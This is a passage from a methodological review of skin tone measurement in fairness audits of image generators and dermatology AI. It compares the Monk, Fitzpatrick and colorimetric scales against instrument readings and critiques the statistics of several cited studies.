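Balestrio first corrected the colours with software that evened out the contrast in lightness and blended the result equally with the original image. The software then took the brightest background pixels as white and adjusted the whole picture to match. After masking out everything but facial skin, it grouped the pixels into four clusters and averaged the largest ones. It then found the colour nearest to that average on each of several scales, including Monk and Fitzpatrick. The paper gives the distance formula as plain CIELAB distance in one place and as CIEDE2000,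 a refined version, in another.

The table gives the average Monk tone, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the percentage of images in the two lightest Fitzpatrick types.

| Prompt | GPT: women (%) | GPT: Monk tone | GPT: types I–II (%) | Gemini: women (%) | Gemini: Monk tone | Gemini: types I–II (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human being | 0.8 | 3.50 (1.51) | 89 | 86.5 | 4.16 (1.49) | 69 |
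| A person | 36.2 | 3.52 (1.48) | 94 | 99.0 | 5.14 (0.61) | 28 |
| An individual | 8.0 | 3.85 (1.38) | 90 | 89.8 | 4.46 (1.68) | 51 |
| Someone | 72.5 | 3.42 (1.45) | 93 | 99.5 | 4.49 (1.34) | 69 |

On both scales, the people in Gemini's images have darker skin tones than those in GPT's. The results for variety differ between the scales. GPT's images are tightly grouped on the Fitzpatrick scale, but on the Monk scale their standard deviation is larger than Gemini's for three of the four prompts. This is probably because the Monk scale's light tones are so close together that small differences between pale faces can move them across several tones. Balestrio nevertheless describes Gemini as more varied on the Monk scale.

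Software that guesses race from a face classified 96.9% of the people in GPT's images and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as White. It classified 38 people in GPT's images as Black and none in Gemini's. Gemini's images had a darker average skin tone, so an audit that measured only skin tone would miss this difference.

GPT's race and colour results are also hard to reconcile. Only about four of its 1,600 images matched Fitzpatrick type IV or darker, so the software must have placed at least 34 of the 38 people classified as Black in types I to III. The race classifier may have been wrong, or the colour correction may have made their skin too light. If a portrait has a grey background, treating its brightest pixels as white could brighten the whole picture, including the face. Balestrio inspected the corrected images but reports no comparison with human skin tone labels.

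Make-up is another possible source of error. Balestrio found that women's skin measured darker than men's and noticed that the generators often gave women blush and warm-toned make-up. The skin mask includes the cheeks, so make-up affects the measurement. Since 94% of Gemini's people were women, compared with 29% of GPT's, make-up could explain some of the difference between the two generators.

The share of women in the images doesn't explain the differences in skin tone between prompts very well. GPT generated far more women for "someone" than for "a human being", but the average Monk tone for "someone" was slightly lighter. Gemini generated almost only women for both "someone" and "a person", yet the averages differed by 0.65 of a tone. Comparing only the women from each generator would be a fairer test.

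### What a light-to-dark scale misses

Even a perfectly measured Monk tone leaves out some information about skin colour. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, argue that fairness audits should also measure hue, meaning how red or yellow the skin is. These researchers, two of them at Sony AI, calculate it from the CIELAB axes:

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*)

Hue angles below 55 degrees count as red and those above as yellow. Thong and colleagues mainly criticise the Fitzpatrick scale, but their criticism also applies to Monk's. Each Monk tone has a single hue, and all except tone 8 are yellow by this rule. The scale therefore has no colour that is both light and red, although this was the most common combination in both face datasets they measured (47% of CelebAMask-HQ and 53% of FFHQ). Mapping such a face to the nearest tone gives it a yellower reference colour, and the label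 doesn't record the mismatch.

Skin hue can affect how software behaves. Thong and colleagues tested Twitter's image-cropping program on pairs made from 739 faces photographed under controlled conditions. The program had an average preference of 61% for lighter faces over darker ones and 58% for redder faces over yellower ones.

They also tested Microsoft's smile detector on photographs edited to change people's skin colour. Its accuracy on people who weren't smiling fell from 81% to 76% with lighter skin and to 70% with redder skin. An audit that used only Monk tones could have missed the larger drop, from redder skin. The editing software sometimes changed other details, such as the background or where a person was looking, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

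Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, avoided Monk tones because they found some too similar to distinguish easily when sampling colours. They instead recorded lightness and hue as continuous measurements. This avoids the sudden jumps between tones in the worked example above, but it doesn't correct for lighting. To limit that problem, their prompts asked for standard ID photos with clean backgrounds.

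One audit gave three image generators 150 prompts naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 images per prompt. It then compared the apparent race of the people in the images with US census figures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones. Among people whom software classified as Black, the average skin lightness in its images was 31.5, close to Monk tone 8. The averages for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast were 48.0 and 50.1, between tones 6 and 7. Counting people by race would not have revealed this difference.

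### Too few people at the darkest tones

Some findings about dark skin are based on very few images. Mucher and colleagues report that Imagen's darkest-skinned faces looked more alike than its lighter ones, which could be a sign of stereotyping. However, only 40 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 images were in that group.

The problem is worse in medical datasets with few patients. In *Envisage*, Agarwal and Bhrany (2026) built a tool that edits a patient's photograph to show a possible result of nose surgery. Their main test had 211 cases but only four people at Monk tone 7, which they acknowledge is too few to support a claim about performance. They estimate they would need 25 to 40 people in each group at tones 7 to 10 to detect a difference of 0.05 in the tool's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

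Even that is probably too few, because reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 between one tone and 200 other patients would take just over 100 people at that tone. This estimate assumes a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is implied by the confidence interval that Agarwal and Bhrany report for all 211 cases.

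## How Monk and Fitzpatrick labels compare with measured skin and in dermatology

Checking whether a Monk tone matches someone's actual skin colour takes an instrument, because comparing labels given by people or programs shows only whether the labels agree. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) compared the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales with colorimeter readings. Several of them had earlier found that Fitzpatrick types are a poor guide to skin lightness.

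### Ratings checked with a colorimeter

In one experiment, 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin on the Monk scale and on a new ten-colour scale designed by Cook and colleagues, and chose a Fitzpatrick type from written descriptions. A colorimeter recorded the colour of their hands and faces. In another experiment, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight strangers, four Black and four White, on either the Monk scale or the new one. Each stranger had been photographed with three cameras, and each rater saw one of the three pictures of each stranger.

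The new Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale covers lightness (L*) values from 70 to 20 in ten even steps. Cook and colleagues based its colours on 2,517 facial readings from their own laboratory.

| Measure | Fitzpatrick | Monk | CST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in self-ratings explained by skin colour, race and viewing conditions | 30% | 57% | 61% |
| Difference in skin lightness per step, self-ratings (L* units) | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
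| Gap between Black and White people of equal lightness, self-ratings (L* units) | 4.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| The same gap when strangers rated photographs (L* units) | not tested | 17.6 | 13.3 |
| Consistency between raters of photographs (intraclass correlation) | not tested | 0.81–0.89 | 0.90–0.92 |

Monk ratings followed measured skin much better than Fitzpatrick types did, but the Monk colours were often far from the skin of the people who chose them. Cook and colleagues calculated the CIELAB distance between each colour and the average hand colour of the people who chose it. Only tones 6, 7 and 9 came within 15 units, while eight of the ten CST colours did on a white background. For comparison, readings from the left and right sides of the same person differed by about 3.5 units.

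The volunteers' skin lightness ranged from about 30 to 70. Only Monk tones 6, 7 and 8 are within that range. Tones 1 to 5 are lighter than any volunteer's skin, and tones 9 and 10 are darker. People can still use the scale to rank skin from light to dark, but they can't treat a tone's reference colour as the colour of a person's skin.

Cook and colleagues had an interest in the result, since they were testing their own scale, CST, against its rivals. CST's low colour error is partly built in, because they designed the scale from the same kind of readings they used to judge it. Its finer response to lightness also comes largely from its spacing, since CST colours are 5.6 lightness units apart, while Monk colours are 8.8 apart on average. The gap by race was almost the same on both scales in steps (2.2 on CST and 2.1 on Monk) and looks smaller on CST only after conversion to lightness units.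 The higher consistency between raters is better evidence for CST, though it comes from only eight faces.

The experiment's statistical model used five traits of the person pictured, including race and lightness, to explain differences among only eight people, so the size of the race effect is much less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because raters from all four racial groups in the experiment judged Black subjects to be darker than White subjects with similar colorimeter readings. An audit by Monk tone may therefore be partly an audit by perceived race, and hiring a more diverse group of labellers may not fix this.

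People who saw the Monk scale on a white background chose tones 0.7 of a step lighter than those who saw it on grey. Every racial group thought CST matched their skin better than Monk did when the background was grey. On white, Asian, Hispanic and White participants preferred Monk, while Black participants still preferred CST.

Human raters had one clear advantage over pixel-based software, because they apparently corrected for most of the difference in exposure between cameras. In photos of the same faces, lightness differed by about 23 units between the brightest and darkest cameras, but the ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 5 or 6.

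### Three clinical comparisons

*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 64 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, with roughly equal numbers of each Fitzpatrick type. Dermatologists assigned the type from patients' answers about burning and tanning. Two raters then judged Monk tones in person at 1,329 places on their bodies, and a colorimeter measured normal skin on 47 patients.

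The raters agreed well on Monk tones, with a weighted kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less when using Pantone's 138-colour guide, with 0.45 for depth of colour and 0.37 for undertone. Weir and colleagues also tested how well each scale separated the colorimeter readings into groups. Monk did clearly better on one index, which compares the spread within categories with the distance between them. A second index was close to zero for every scale, meaning a typical reading was about as close to a neighbouring category as to its own.

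This test put the Fitzpatrick scale at a disadvantage because each patient had one Fitzpatrick type for the whole body but a separate Monk tone for each site. A patient's forehead and the sole of their foot could differ greatly in colour and still have the same type. When Weir and colleagues analysed body sites separately, Fitzpatrick still had the weakest groups at most sites on the first index, though Pantone did worst on the second. They concluded that Fitzpatrick type is not a proxy for skin tone, but that no method worked reliably everywhere.

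In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for Monk over Fitzpatrick. Three annotators used photographs to rate the foreheads and cheeks of 90 surgical patients at the San Francisco veterans' hospital, judging each image three times on both scales. Each annotator was consistent across repeated ratings but often disagreed with the others. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 for Monk and from 0.29 to 0.63 for Fitzpatrick. But the annotators ranked the patients in a similar order from light to dark, so at least one of them probably gave consistently lighter or darker ratings than the others.

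The patients also rated themselves, without a mirror, and chose more extreme tones than the annotators did. Cu and colleagues write that darker self-ratings went with lighter annotator ratings, with a slope of −0.82 on the Monk scale, but they describe the outcome in a table note as the difference between the two ratings. If the slope is for that difference, annotators' ratings were actually about 0.18 of a tone darker for each tone darker that patients rated themselves. Nobody measured the patients' skin, so the study can't show who was right. Cu and colleagues advise caution when using either scale in fairness tests.

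*Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, a conference poster by Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, reports the largest of the three comparisons, which included 517 adults at dermatology clinics in Rotterdam. Trained investigators rated the participants on both scales, the participants rated themselves without seeing the investigators' ratings, and a spectrophotometer measured the skin color of their forearms. Monk tones correlated more strongly with measured ITA than Fitzpatrick types did, particularly when people rated themselves.

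Although Monk has ten categories and Fitzpatrick has six, the average spread of skin tones within a Monk category was only 14% smaller. Diamantidis and colleagues also tried the three groups of Monk tones in draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on testing pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. About two-thirds of the middle group, tones 5 to 7, overlapped in measured pigmentation with tones 1 to 4, and 63% overlapped with tones 8 to 10. The researchers recommend using an instrument to measure skin where possible, and Monk rather than Fitzpatrick when labeling it.

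### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Source of Fitzpatrick type | What the figures compare | Monk | Fitzpatrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weir and colleagues | Questions about sun | Separation of colorimeter readings (lower is better) | 2.70 | 10.59 |
| Cu and colleagues | Colour chart | Agreement among three annotators (intraclass correlation) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Diamantidis and colleagues | Trained investigators | Agreement with self-ratings (weighted kappa) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
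| Diamantidis and colleagues | Trained investigators | Spread of ITA within a category | 11.8° | 13.7° |

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams meaning different things by "the Fitzpatrick scale". The San Francisco team used a six-colour chart found online, so its annotators were comparing two colour charts and, unsurprisingly, had the same trouble with both. The New York team used the original scale, which is based more on how skin reacts to sun than on its colour.

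Cu and colleagues tested whether labellers agree with each other, while the New York and Rotterdam teams also tested whether labels match instrument readings. The New York raters saw patients in one room with standard lighting, whereas the San Francisco annotators worked from photographs on unstandardised screens.

The kappa values aren't directly comparable either. Weir and colleagues used linear weights, which give a one-tone disagreement on the Monk scale a ninth of the maximum penalty. Diamantidis and colleagues used quadratic weights, which reduce that penalty to one eighty-first, compared with one twenty-fifth for a one-step disagreement on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. This may account for part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.76, but it can't explain Monk's closer match to the spectrophotometer.

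Instruments can also disagree with each other. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial devices on 52 foreheads. Each device gave repeatable readings, but the ITA from the Nix Spectro 2 averaged 36 degrees lower than that from the Delfin SkinColorCatch. One participant who reported the lightest Fitzpatrick type got a Nix reading in the range for the darkest. The New York team used the Delfin device, which closely matched a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer in a larger study in San Francisco.

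### Why one scale can't be converted into the other

That larger study also shows why a fixed conversion table would fail. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Ellis Monk, assessed 789 adults, who were either healthy volunteers or intensive-care patients. They sorted people into light, medium and dark groups by several methods. They classified 26% as dark with a six-colour Fitzpatrick chart and 16% with the Monk scale. With instrument measurements, the figure was 14% at the usual cut-off (an ITA below −30 degrees) and 7% at a stricter one (below −50).

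Lipnick and colleagues found that 41% of the people classed as dark on the Fitzpatrick chart had a medium Monk tone (4 to 7). People with medium Monk tones included every Fitzpatrick type from I to VI. Converting each Fitzpatrick type to a single Monk tone would therefore mislabel many people, and could make a study appear to have more dark-skinned participants than it did.

A person's sun-reaction type also applies to the whole body and doesn't change with a tan, whereas skin colour varies by season and across the body. In the same study, the average ITA was 10 degrees on the forehead and 27 on the inner upper arm. Researchers can compare the scales in SCIN, a public collection of more than 10,000 skin photographs with both kinds of label. Labellers estimated the Monk tones and some of the Fitzpatrick types from the photographs, but other Fitzpatrick types come from contributors' answers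 about tanning. A pattern found with one kind of Fitzpatrick label might not hold for the other.

### The claim of 89–92% accuracy

*Beyond Fitzpatrick* (Ulrich, Zink and colleagues, 2025), a study from Munich, describes software that finds a patient's forearms or the bridge of the nose in a photograph, calculates the average ITA and converts it to a category on each scale. It reports 89–92% accuracy for Monk and 0–20% for Fitzpatrick when compared with labels from trained researchers.

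The two figures are based on different standards of success. Ulrich and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the scale. This allows an error of one tone on the ten-tone Monk scale but no error on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, where one type is more than 10% of the scale. They also reported results with a 20% margin, which they describe as roughly one Fitzpatrick type.

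| Patient photographs | Monk, 10% margin (one tone) | Monk, 20% margin (two tones) | Fitzpatrick, 10% margin (exact) | Fitzpatrick, 20% margin (about one type) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 89.0% | 98.2% | 20.2% | 42.2% |
| Arm | 91.6% | 97.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

If an error of one step is allowed on both scales, accuracy for faces is 89% on the Monk scale and 42% on Fitzpatrick, instead of 89% and 20%. For arms the gap is still very large, but the Fitzpatrick result looks like a fault in the conversion. The software was right about only one arm out of 214 (0.5%), when random guessing would get about 36 right. Errors that consistent suggest that the cut-offs didn't suit the photographs, and they are little evidence of how well another program could estimate Fitzpatrick types.

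Ulrich and colleagues justify the margin partly by arguing that each Monk tone covers a narrow range of ITA. But in their table, the ranges are wide in the middle of the scale, where many of their images were. Tone 5 runs from 31 to 58 degrees and tone 6 from −5 to 31. If a researcher labelled someone as tone 5, the software could return any ITA from −5 to 68 degrees and still be counted as correct. In the categories that Lipnick and colleagues used, that range spans very light to brown skin.

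The balanced accuracy was only 66–68% for Monk even with the one-tone margin. For individual tones, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 100%.

The cut-offs are doubtful because Ulrich and colleagues placed them halfway between the ITAs of Monk's reference colours. Under these cut-offs, only skin with an ITA above 57.5 degrees can be tone 4 or lighter. Lipnick and colleagues found that 0.7% of their participants had a forehead ITA above 55 degrees, while investigators in Rotterdam gave 54% of people a tone from 1 to 4. The Rotterdam group may have had lighter skin, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People seem to use the light tones for skin far darker than the printed colours, so a conversion based on those colours won't reproduce their labels.

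### Labelling skin-lesion images

Software that detects skin cancer is usually trained on dermoscopic images, which are magnified close-ups of moles and other lesions. Most public collections have no skin tone labels, but Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* has 4,879 images from the 64 New York patients, with Fitzpatrick, Monk, Pantone and colorimeter data. Anyone can reuse it if they credit the source.

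Weir and colleagues used 587 of these images to test a melanoma detector on lesions that dermatologists had judged harmless. Risk scores differed more between distant Monk tones than between distant Fitzpatrick types, with higher average scores at tones 8 and 9, and the researchers suggest that Monk labels may reveal bias better. However, the statistic they used, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, tends to be larger when groups are small. Even with no real difference, it would average about 0.3 between the 11 lesions at tone 9 and the 53 at tone 1, but about 0.13 between two Fitzpatrick types with around 100 lesions each. The test included no cancers, so it provides evidence about false alarms but not missed melanomas.

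To label older collections, Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MST-AI*, developed software that estimates Monk tones from dermoscopic images. Monk was a co-author of this study too. The software removes the dark frame around the picture, uses a neural network to cut out the lesion, and models the range of colours in the remaining skin. It then compares this with the range of colours in each Monk tone, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

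D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is how common colour x is in the Monk tone and Q(x) is how common it is in the skin. A smaller D means a closer match. The software turns the ten results into scores that add up to 1:

score for tone m = softmax(1 − Dₘ / largest D)

This formula keeps every score between about 4% and 23%, so the scores rank the tones but aren't probabilities that a label is right.

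Khalkhali and colleagues tested the software on about 1,600 images and reported a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68 with manual annotation. But the annotator only drew a rectangle around normal skin, and the software scored the colours inside it. The test therefore shows how well the software finds normal skin, not whether its Monk tone would match a person's judgement or a colorimeter reading.

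That gap is serious because colour in dermoscopic images can be badly misleading. When Weir and colleagues calculated ITA from the images' pixels, its agreement with the colorimeter was between 0.00 and 0.19, where 1 is perfect. The result depended on the lighting mode and the camera's colour processing, and MST-AI doesn't correct for either.

In *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the New York images to predict colorimeter readings, and tested it on patients excluded from training. Its ITA estimates had 94% agreement with the colorimeter, compared with 44% and 58% for two methods based on averaging or grouping pixels. Repeated colorimeter readings had 98% agreement with each other.

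This is the best evidence so far that software can recover skin colour from dermoscopic images, although the colorimeter readings came from only 47 patients at one hospital. The network predicts ITA, not Monk tones, and converting its output to Monk tones would bring back the problem with the Munich cut-offs. ITA is probably more useful for an audit, since it doesn't sort a continuous measurement into ten uneven categories.

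A separate network for Fitzpatrick types did less well. Its kappa against dermatologists' labels was 0.53, compared with 0.66 for labels crowdsourced through an app. Benčević and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1% of people in two public collections, ISIC 2020 and MILK10k, have types V or VI. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the network tended to classify people with those types as lighter than they were.

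In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) at King's College London examined whether finer skin tone labels lead to better cancer detectors. They trained each model on 165 images to tell harmless lesions from cancers. A model trained only on Fitzpatrick types I and II scored 0.87 on that group (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), while one trained on a mixture of types I to IV scored 0.84. For types III and IV, the score fell from 0.89 with a model trained only on those types to 0.86 with the mixture, which could be chance.

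Shah and colleagues see this as a reason to move from Fitzpatrick to a scale such as Monk, but they didn't test Monk. Merging the groups also meant that each model had fewer training images of the people it was later tested on, which could explain the drop by itself. Monk's ten tones would allow more specific training groups, but each group would have fewer images, and images of the darkest tones are already scarce.

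### Why dermatologists still use Fitzpatrick

Fitzpatrick types remain useful for their original purpose. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* lists their clinical uses as assessing how skin will react to ultraviolet treatment, estimating skin cancer risk and predicting how well patients will tolerate lasers and chemical peels. A Monk tone records colour but not how easily skin burns, so it can't simply replace a Fitzpatrick type in these decisions.

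Researchers also use Fitzpatrick labels because they often have no other label for comparing a new model with earlier results. Of the eight collections of real images that Benčević and colleagues used, six have Fitzpatrick labels, and only two of those, SCIN and the New York dataset, also have Monk labels. In the largest of the six, Fitzpatrick17k, labellers judged skin type from photographs. Its 16,577 labels are estimates of how dark someone looks, so a doctor couldn't use them to set a dose of ultraviolet light.
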